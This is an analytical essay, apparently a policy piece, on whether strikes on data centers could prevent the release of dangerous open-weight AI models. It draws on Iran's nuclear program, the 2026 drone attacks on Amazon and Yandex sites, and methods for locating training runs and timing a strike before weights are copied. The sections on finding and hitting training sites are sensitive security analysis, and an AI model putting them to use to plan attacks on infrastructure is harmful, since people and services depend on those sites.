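There is strong evidence that the strikes badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out and saw no way for the bombed plants to produce weapons-grade uranium. Iranian officials also said the damage had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. There is no public evidence that Iran has since resumed enrichment or built a bomb.

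But the strikes also ended the inspections that had shown where the program stood. The estimate of nine months to a year is for how long Iran would need after deciding to build a weapon. More time than that has passed since June 2025, so if the estimate is right and Iran decided immediately, it could have a bomb by now. It probably doesn't, since it would have had to do the work in secret, under close foreign surveillance and partly during a war. Inspectors could once have provided much better evidence, although their view was also incomplete, because Iran had shut them out of its centrifuge workshops for four years before the bombing.

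I would put more weight on the setback if the uranium were accounted for.

The plants are destroyed or nearly destroyed. But how long Iran would need to build a bomb depends mostly on whether it can reach the uranium and how many spare centrifuges it has, and both are hard to determine from satellite images.

### The plant and its product

Fordow was deep inside a mountain, but an enrichment plant stays in one place, and the United States knew its location and could spend years preparing a bomb for it. The enriched uranium takes up little space, and Iran could move it before an attack or dig it out afterward.

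Iran's 60% enriched uranium keeps its value even if the enrichment plants are destroyed, because most of the work is already done. By the standard enrichment formula, making enough 90% material for a bomb takes about 80 times as much work from natural uranium as from 60% material. Iran's plants had therefore done almost 99% of the work before the strikes, and a much smaller plant could do the rest. Syria's unenriched uranium, by contrast, lost its value when its reactor was destroyed.

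A model's weights resemble Iran's uranium stockpile because they are compact and outlast the data center that produced them. A checkpoint from late in a training run is somewhat like uranium enriched to 60%, since whoever has it can finish training with a fraction of the original compute.

The comparison between uranium and model weights fails because uranium cannot be copied. Iran had 440.9 kilograms, and moving some of it to Pickaxe Mountain would have left less at Isfahan. If inspectors one day find and weigh the whole stock, they will know that none is missing, and Iran could then dilute it or ship it abroad. But an inspector who finds one copy of a model's weights cannot tell from it how many others exist.

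Each bomb would also use up about a tenth of Iran's uranium stock, whereas any number of people can run the same model at once. A leading model may be outclassed within months, while uranium-235 takes 700 million years to lose half its atoms. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be no safer after a better one appeared.

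## Data centers attacked in the wars of 2026

When Iran retaliated for the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026, its drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. In October, Ukraine attacked the data centers of Yandex, often called Russia's Google, with drones. Neither country said it was trying to stop an AI model, but the attacks are the best evidence yet of what fire, water and lost power do to large data centers and the data stored in them.

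### Amazon in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud division rents computers and storage to other businesses. It groups its data centers into regions and splits each region into availability zones. As Tom's Hardware explains, the zones are physically separate and have their own power, cooling and networks, so a region should be able to lose one zone and keep running. The region in the United Arab Emirates had three zones.

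On 1 March objects struck a data center in one of these zones and started a fire. 404 Media reported that the fire department shut off the power, including the generators, while it fought the fire. Amazon later said that drones had directly hit two of its data centers in the Emirates and that another had landed near one in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires did more damage. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* called this the first disruption of its kind.

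Two of the three zones in the Emirates largely stopped working. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. They work best against accidents, which rarely happen in two places together. If a fire has one chance in a thousand of disabling any given zone this year, the chance that separate fires disable two particular zones is one in a million, but an enemy with several drones can hit both on the same day.

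Amazon at first greatly underestimated how long its Bahrain region would take to recover. Its updates, collected in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), soon described a "localized power issue" that would take many hours to fix. Later on 2 March Amazon raised the estimate to at least a day, and on 3 March it stopped giving one. In April a second zone failed and the whole region went down. By 30 April Amazon expected recovery to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice from MongoDB, a database company that used both regions. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported a claim by Iranian state media that cruise missiles had destroyed the site in reply to American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant. Amazon blamed the conflict for the damage but did not mention missiles in its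 updates.

Within days of the attack, customers in the Emirates could again save new files to Amazon's main storage service and retrieve them, but full access to files from before the attack depended on repairing the damaged sites.

### What Amazon could not restore

On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore some of the data (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces the full statements from Amazon's status page. In the Emirates, Amazon could not restore anything customers had kept only in one of the three zones, and it was still trying to recover resources in the other two. In Bahrain, it could not restore anything customers had kept only in that region. Amazon said the damage there exceeded what even services spread across several zones could withstand.

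Amazon said most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they had managed to copy out, but it gave no number and had an interest in making the losses sound small. Customers still had their data if they kept a copy in another region, such as Ireland, but those who kept every copy in Bahrain could lose them all, even if they had three.

Customers in Bahrain also had some warning. On 2 March Amazon began urging them to copy their data elsewhere, and the second zone did not fail until April. Most moved in that time, but those who did not were stuck. MongoDB told its customers that databases in Bahrain could not be moved or backed up.

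Amazon is replacing the equipment in the Emirates and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. By then the Bahrain region will probably have been down for about nine months.

### Yandex and its supercomputers

Yandex recovered much faster. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that drones hit a data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of 7–8 October. It housed Chervonenkis, the most powerful supercomputer that Russia has publicly disclosed, and Lyapunov, the third most powerful. The next night Ukraine attacked Yandex's largest data center, in Kaluga, and on the night of 10–11 October it attacked one in Vladimir that housed another supercomputer, Galushkin.

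The attacks halted two of Yandex's six data centers and knocked out parts of a third. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes failures in email, payments and taxi apps, some as far away as Kyrgyzstan. Some users said their money was frozen. The outage also disrupted services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar.

Specialists expected the supercomputers to be badly damaged. Yandex cooled them with outside air, which could have carried soot onto the circuit boards. Soot can corrode the contacts and, because it conducts electricity, cause short circuits. The specialists thought cleaning might take months and replacing ruined chips years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published on 16 October, also predicted a setback, because the machines used American-designed Nvidia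 A100 chips that Russia could not easily replace.

Ten days later Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). It said they would resume training language models once they were back online. This is Yandex's own account, given three days before it reported its quarterly results, while the machines were still switched off. If it is true, the most valuable equipment in those buildings survived the attacks and was moved out within three weeks, which couldn't be done with a reactor. Moving the far larger clusters that train leading models would be much harder, though not necessarily slower than building new ones.

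By 29 October Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). The same day it withdrew its financial forecast for the year, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026). An industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) thought delivery of replacement equipment could take up to six months.

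In November Yandex reported that it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). It could not recover the other 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Amazon had not published a comparable figure.

| | Amazon, Emirates | Amazon, Bahrain | Yandex |
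|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Two of three zones in March; all three affected by September | One zone in March, a second in April | Three of six data centers in October |
| Service | Badly impaired, with no date for full recovery | Whole region down since April | Key functions back in three weeks |
| Data lost for good | Whatever customers kept only in one zone | Whatever customers kept only in the region | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |

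Yandex probably recovered sooner because half of its data centers were untouched and much of the equipment in the others survived. It may also have been in more of a hurry, since Amazon could send Gulf customers to its data centers in other countries.

### Copies of a model's weights

The weights of a finished model are about the easiest data to protect from such an attack. They do not change, so a copy from six months ago is as good as the original, whereas a bank's records change all day and last night's backup is already out of date. Amazon's customers in Bahrain had weeks to move their data after the first drone attack, and a developer would need only hours to copy the weights.

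A developer could still lose a model if one attack could reach every copy. Fear of theft somewhat encourages developers to keep fewer copies, because they have to guard each one. A secret model is therefore easier to destroy than a published one, but the developer keeps the model if even one copy survives.

To resume a training run smoothly, engineers need both the weights and the running averages that the software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. These averages can make a checkpoint several times larger than the finished model. A developer may therefore keep most checkpoints close to the chips and send copies elsewhere less often, so a strike could destroy more work than an ordinary hardware failure would.

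Finding other chips would be harder. Amazon's customers could restart their work elsewhere because other regions had enough spare capacity for them. A training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips needs far more capacity than an ordinary company's website and databases. Justin Copie, who runs a firm that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is.

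### Attacks with other aims

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Ukraine's government called its attacks on Yandex a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Both were acts of retaliation or pressure in open war, not preventive strikes in the sense used for raids on nuclear programs.

The targets also make these attacks poor tests of whether bombing can stop a leading model. The Amazon sites provided general cloud services. Yandex trained models on its supercomputers, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. No developer is known to have lost a frontier training run in any of the attacks. If Yandex had a run in progress in October, it could presumably resume it from a checkpoint once the supercomputers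 were working again.

The attackers' aims made their task easier in two ways. They had no deadline, because disrupting a data center full of paying customers is useful on any day of a war. They could also count a temporary outage as a success. Although Yandex restored its key functions within three weeks, the outages seriously disrupted daily life in Russia. A delay of that length would be of little use to a government trying to prevent a dangerous model.

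The record of how countries respond to such attacks is discouraging. Ukraine responded to attacks on its data centers by attacking Russian ones, and the following week it hit another that Russia's largest bank was building. Iran has since threatened to attack data centers too. Its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said in October that Iran would attack American technology sites in the region if the United States struck again, according to Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). He repeated the threat to CNN on 30 November, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* reports that he meant data centers that American companies were building for AI.

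Rezaei said such attacks could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (quoted in Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). The first attacks give little support for this. Amazon lost its Bahrain region and much of its Emirates region in the spring, but its cloud division still took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, a record pace. But the planned AI campuses are much larger, and investors have bet heavily on them, so the financial damage could be worse than the loss of computing alone would suggest.

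### Spreading out or digging in

Companies and governments in the Gulf are already reconsidering what to build there. The Council on Foreign Relations says that insurance costs are rising and that the Emirates' plan for Stargate, an AI campus first conceived at ten square miles, is reportedly under review. It argues that data centers are vulnerable because they are large, fixed in place and slow to replace. An ordinary one covers about 100,000 square feet, more than a soccer field. Operators cannot move it out of danger the way the United States could fly its bombers out of Britain when it thought they were at risk.

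One answer is to spread the computing out. This works well for stored data, since a second copy costs little and needs no staff of its own. It is more expensive for services, because a company must pay for spare computers that stand idle until something goes wrong. Some countries also require certain data to stay within their borders, so a customer may have no second region to use. Training is the hardest to spread out, because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results and developers usually put them close together.

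The other answer is to protect the data centers. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering underground data centers. Air defenses could cover some sites, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or Google can promise their Gulf customers no further disruption. After the attacks on Yandex, people in the Russian industry expected cloud prices to rise, partly to pay for protection.

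How much protection is worth buying depends on the attacker. A modest amount of concrete might have kept out the drones that hit Amazon's and Yandex's data centers, but the mountain above Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow did not protect it from American bombs.

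## Locating a training run

Iran and Ukraine could hit almost any data center belonging to the company they wanted to hurt, but a government trying to stop one AI model would have to find the place where the developer was training it. The government would need to know where the large data centers are, which one the developer is using to train the model, and whether the developer intends to publish the weights. Public evidence about where data centers are is good. Evidence about which models are being trained in them is much poorer, and nothing about a building shows whether the developer plans to publish the weights.

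### Mapping the data centers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, researchers start with company announcements, news reports and social media posts. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for large areas of newly cleared land. From above, an AI data center looks different from a warehouse because it has rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

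Permit applications contain much of the information missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American operator normally needs an air-quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the owner's name and blueprints of the site.

The researchers then estimate how much power the computers use:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

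The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies rather than computers. At one Google building the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A figure in a permit for the building gave almost exactly the same capacity. But the researchers once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They think that about 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

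They estimate the number of chips from the power, usually guessing the type from what the owner has recently bought. They express the result as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would do the same work.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when the database launched in November 2025. The database now covers 96 sites, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated their share at 46%. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%, so the database could be missing anything from 21% to 70% of the total. Some of the missing capacity is in data centers of under 100 megawatts, which attract less attention but could together account for a lot of it.

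Governments presumably know more than this, since they have spies, intercepted messages and better satellites. Private customers can also buy information about data centers. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a data center model that relies partly on satellite images.

### The thinner record for China

Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, partly because most of the computing is there. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of the world's advanced AI clusters at almost three-quarters in May 2025, so even a complete database would list mostly American sites.

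But the evidence for China is also weaker. The researchers depend on permits to learn what a company intends to build, and the publication of permits varies a great deal between countries. Without them, Epoch AI could still estimate the present size of a Huawei data center in northern China from satellite images, company statements and the chips Huawei had available. It estimated about 170 megawatts and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. The site's future size is much less certain, because the suggestion that it might grow to as many as 50 buildings comes from a single report.

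A map of data centers in China would also leave out much of the computing that Chinese developers use. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, so some of the Western chips that Chinese developers use are in other countries.

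### DeepSeek-V3

A map of large sites helps an attacker only if the model is being trained at one of them. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, did not need a large site. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. (A GPU is the type of chip on which most developers train their models, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for an hour.) If all the chips worked the whole time, the run lasted

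2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

Each H800 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips together needed about 1.4 megawatts. Multiplying this by 1.74, Epoch AI's rule of thumb for including the rest of the servers and the network, gives 2.5 megawatts. Cooling and other losses add 20% to 40%, for a total of 3 to 3.5 megawatts.

The largest site in the database has an IT power of 1,037 megawatts, about 400 times what DeepSeek's chips and servers needed. The site with the most computing capacity has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, though it exchanges data with other chips more slowly. With 5% of its chips, that site could in principle repeat the whole run in about two days, and an outside observer would have little chance of noticing.

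DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research and trial runs, so developing the model took more computing than the final run alone. But the final run produced the weights. In its report, DeepSeek was unusually open about the size of the cluster but did not disclose its location.

### Kimi K3

Open models have grown since DeepSeek-V3, which is now two years old. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each piece of text, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion.

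Much less is known about how and where Moonshot trained Kimi K3. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's long summary of the 47-page report, describes the model's design and training software in detail but doesn't say how many chips were used, how long training took or where it happened.

The computing needed for a main training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses at a time multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. K3 uses 2.8 times as many weights at a time as DeepSeek-V3. If it also learned from two to four times as much text, which is my guess, its main run took about 6 to 11 times as much computing. Doing that in 57 days on DeepSeek's chips would take roughly 14 to 28 megawatts of IT power, and less on newer chips. Post-training would add to the total, but even a run several times larger would fit inside a 100-megawatt data center.

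On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using more such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which American companies may not sell to Chinese ones. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports a US government claim that Moonshot had rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models.

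If Kratsios was right, the government knew the type of chip and the country, but could say only that training was the "likely" purpose. He also spoke six days after Moonshot launched K3. American intelligence may have known more, and earlier, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone outside Moonshot could have located K3's training site during the run.

### Rented chips

An AI developer often doesn't own the data center it uses. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave Epoch's researchers unsure who uses it and how much, because the rental agreements are often secret. Drone video and thermal images can help show that a data center is operating, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, or whose model it is. Similarly, American analysts found the Syrian reactor's building before they knew its purpose.

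A single developer's computing can be scattered across countries. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot was seeking remote access to chips in Europe, as Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Moonshot also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes loan documents in which Bloomberg found traces of another arrangement. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers in western China for $64.8 million. The owner was a Beijing company, which describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and had used the servers and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and it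 has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, an eighth of the number DeepSeek used for V3. That is too few for the main training run of a model like K3, though it could be enough for some post-training or for serving customers. So even if the documents are genuine, they link a company to a city without showing that any particular model was trained there.

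Foreign rentals create another problem for an attacker, because the chips may be in a neutral country or even an allied one, such as Thailand, a treaty ally of the United States. In such cases, a government has easier options than bombing. Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal in the same week that the United States announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. American officials didn't need to find out what Moonshot planned to train there. But the rule works only on suppliers that obey it, and Moonshot can look for suppliers that don't.

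### Training in several places at once

A developer can also divide one run among several data centers. Usually each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. The sites then combine their adjustments so the copies stay identical.

The difficulty is that the sites must exchange so much data. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the adjustments to the weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending them takes about 11 seconds over a connection that carries a trillion bits per second. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange adjustments after every step, they could be waiting for about a third of the time. Engineers can reduce the wait by sending data while the chips are still calculating, or by letting each site train alone for longer. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a method called DiLoCo to show that eight groups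 of chips could exchange data 500 times less often and still produce an equally good small model. With 20-second steps, the sites would send data for 11 seconds about every three hours.

Leading developers already train across several sites. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 says the company divided the training among several data centers and combined the results after every step.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) concluded that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites, linked by a network thousands of kilometers long, without greatly increasing the time or cost. A separate Epoch study the same year looked at training over the ordinary internet, in which people pool chips they own in different places. The largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models. They were growing faster, but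 at those rates would need years to catch up.

In the 10-gigawatt case, the 24 sites would average more than 400 megawatts each, and every one would still be large enough for an attacker to find. But if the sites were equal in size, destroying one would remove only about 4% of the developer's computing, and the others would hold complete copies of the model. Training over the internet would leave no large site to find, but for now it produces models well behind the leading ones.

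### Post-training and borrowed models

The final stage of training may need much less computing than the main run. DeepSeek reported 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3, less than 0.2% of the total. Five chips could do that work in six weeks, and no satellite could detect a project of that size.

Post-training has since become much larger. For K3, Moonshot trained nine separate "teacher" models and combined their skills in one model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. During training and testing, Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are small, isolated virtual computers where the model can practice tasks. This must have taken far more than five chips, but such work is easier to divide among sites than the main run because many copies of a model can practice separately and send back only the results.

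A developer can also skip the main run by starting from weights that someone else has published. Moonshot used its own published weights to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as a post-trained version of K3. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of AI benchmarks. K3's weights had been public for three months when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, so any group with enough chips and skill could have tried something similar at its own site.

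Developers can borrow from closed models as well, by training on their answers, which is called distillation. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training K3 this way on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model. If the accusation is true, part of what K3 learned came from computing that Anthropic had paid for.

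### What outsiders can verify

Researchers on AI treaties have studied a closely related problem, how one country could check that another was keeping a promise not to train certain models. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten methods of detecting unauthorized data centers and training runs. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories, and AI developers. The last two rely on the chips to report their location or activity.

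The methods that work from a distance are best at finding chips and data centers. Whistleblowers are the exception, since an employee may know exactly what a company is training, but no government can count on one coming forward. Inspectors need access to the building, the developer's records or the hardware to learn reliably what a known data center is doing.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI work through security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people, including whistleblowers. Much of this technology did not exist yet, or nobody had tested it against someone determined to cheat. Barnett and Scher likewise list as an open question how governments could monitor computing they already know about.

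A country that expects an attack has little reason to let the likely attacker install monitoring devices in its data centers. Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors after its nuclear sites were bombed. The most reliable ways to identify a training run are therefore available mainly to governments that have an agreement and are not about to attack each other.

### Larger runs leave more traces

The largest training runs may become somewhat easier to locate because they are still growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt data center as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. DeepSeek-V3's training run, at 3 megawatts, would be a poor guide to how easily an observer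 could locate one that needed hundreds.

Such sites are hard to miss and slow to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data center takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 in Germany. They calculate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million, so any precaution that slowed construction would be expensive. In that time the owner has to arrange power, hire builders, borrow money and buy chips, all of which involve people and records outside the company.

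Moonshot's next model, K4, may fit this pattern. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the model would be significantly larger than K3 and that the company was looking for more Blackwell chips. A company that needs thousands of scarce chips has to approach many suppliers, and some of them will talk. The disputed loan documents came to light even though they concerned only 32 servers.

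Staff are another source. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an article from the newsletter Tech Buzz China, examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the company's computing infrastructure and training methods in detail. Intelligence services may well have better sources inside AI companies than a newsletter does.

This argument is strong for the largest models of the leading American companies. Training them requires enormous sites, and Epoch's database links several of those sites to OpenAI or Anthropic. But these companies generally keep the weights of their best models private, so most of the runs that are easiest to find would not lead to a public release. The argument is moderately strong for a large new open model such as K4, if Moonshot trains it mainly in one place.

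The case that a training run can be located is weak for smaller open models and for models built on published weights. Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods let it use computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. If another developer made the same improvement, it could match an existing model with 40% of the computing, and a second such improvement would reduce that to 16%. So even if the first model able to help someone make a biological weapon came from a huge, well-known data center, an open model with the same ability might come a year or two later from a site that nobody was watching. People also disagree about how visible rivals' projects are, which is central to the debate over deterring those projects by threatening sabotage.

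### Will the developer publish the weights?

Training an open model takes the same chips, power and buildings as training a closed one, so an observer has to judge from a company's statements and past behavior whether it will publish its weights.

Sometimes a company announces that it will release a model's weights. When Moonshot launched K3, it promised on its Kimi website to release the full weights by 27 July, and it published them that day. In October it named 4 November as the date for K3.1 Pro, and by 5 November TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were online. Such announcements are better evidence of a planned release than any satellite image, but Moonshot made both after the model was finished. During training, outsiders would have had to rely on Moonshot's record of publishing its models. That record is a good guide to what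 Moonshot will do next, but a company can change its policy, and a new developer has no record.

The uncertainties multiply. Suppose a government is 90% sure that its list includes the site of a particular training run, 50% sure that it has picked the right site from the list, and 80% sure that the developer will publish the model. The chance that all three are true is then 36%.

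## Timing a release: from saved weights to public download

A government that had found the right site and correctly judged that the developer meant to publish would still have to attack before a usable copy of the weights left the site. Israel had about six months to destroy Syria's reactor after learning what it was. A government trying to stop a model's release may have only weeks, and nothing visible from outside shows when it is too late.

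### How five models became public

In late February 2023 Meta invited researchers to apply for the weights of its LLaMA model and said it would approve them case by case. On 3 March, a week after applications opened, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link led to a torrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central copy to take down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that somebody then asked Meta to add the torrent link to its page for the model. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said LLaMA was still fairly closed to the public but now "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

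In December 2023 the French company Mistral deliberately released a model in much the same way, by posting a torrent link without announcing it first.

DeepSeek gave some notice of R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek (2024) put a preview online and promised that open models were "coming soon". The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* pointed out that the company did not name a date. Sixty-one days later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) published the weights and opened the finished model to users.

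DeepSeek's technical reports show roughly how long training took before R1's release. R1 and the earlier DeepSeek-V3 were built from the same base, the model at the end of the main training run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that run took about 54 of the 57 days of V3's training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that turning the base into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, including work on an experimental version called R1-Zero. That is about 12 days on 512 chips.

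DeepSeek did not say when it finished R1. The base model was trained on text dating up to July 2024, and its main training run took 54 days, so DeepSeek could hardly have finished R1 before September. The gap between finishing R1 and publishing it was therefore at most about four months, and probably much shorter. By December, DeepSeek had already used an earlier model in the R1 series to improve V3.

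Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and, as promised, published the weights on 27 July. In between, people could use the model only through Moonshot's own services. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported the plan in advance. The *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, had a countdown clock, and with less than two days left, 230 people were waiting for the release. The files totaled 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). By 4 August another user had posted a copy of *Kimi K3* there, split into 96 files.

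Moonshot has not said when K3's training ended, but the finished model existed for at least 11 days before the weights came out. A usable version existed earlier. In its launch post, *Kimi K3*, the company says that late in development an early version did most of the team's work on tuning low-level code for chips.

K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern three months later, with 12 days between its launch and the promised date.

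| Model | First public notice | Weights public | Warning of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Late February 2023 | 3 March 2023 | None, because it was a leak |
| Mistral's model | None | December 2023 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 61 days, without a date |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days, with a date |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | 12 days, with a date |

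Whenever a developer on this list gave notice, it already had a working version of the model.

### Copying takes minutes

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) has one trillion weights. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits, and eight bits make a byte, so a model of that size takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes = 500 gigabytes

A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second moves this in

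4,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 400 seconds

or 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The same calculation for other models and slower connections gives these times:

| Files | 10 gigabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LLaMA model, 65 billion weights at 16 bits (130 GB) | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| One trillion weights at 4 bits (500 GB) | 7 minutes | 67 minutes | 11 hours |
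| Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 21 minutes | 3½ hours | 35 hours |

Real transfers are somewhat slower, because connections rarely run at full speed. A checkpoint with everything needed to resume training is much larger than the finished model, but even one 20 times the size of the 500-gigabyte file would take less than two and a half hours on the fastest of these connections.

An attacker therefore can't count on intercepting the weights in transit, because a developer can send a copy elsewhere on the day it saves one. Syria, by contrast, would have needed months of reactor operation and then reprocessing before it had anything worth moving.

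### The timing condition

A strike can prevent a release only if

time to detect + confirm + decide + attack < time until a usable copy leaves the site

with both sides counted from the start of the training run. "Usable" includes a checkpoint from late in the run as well as the finished model.

Israel bombed the Syrian reactor 182 days after Mossad's chief briefed the prime minister on photographs of it. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 57 days. A government that identified the training run on its first day and then moved at Israel's pace would have attacked about 125 days after training ended. This estimate favors the attacker, because the 182 days exclude the time American analysts spent looking at the building without knowing what it was.

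To strike by R1's release date of 20 January 2025, a government moving at the Syrian pace would have had to identify the project by 22 July 2024. The base model's training data runs to that month, so the main training run had probably not begun or had only just begun. There would have been almost nothing to identify except a cluster of 2,048 chips.

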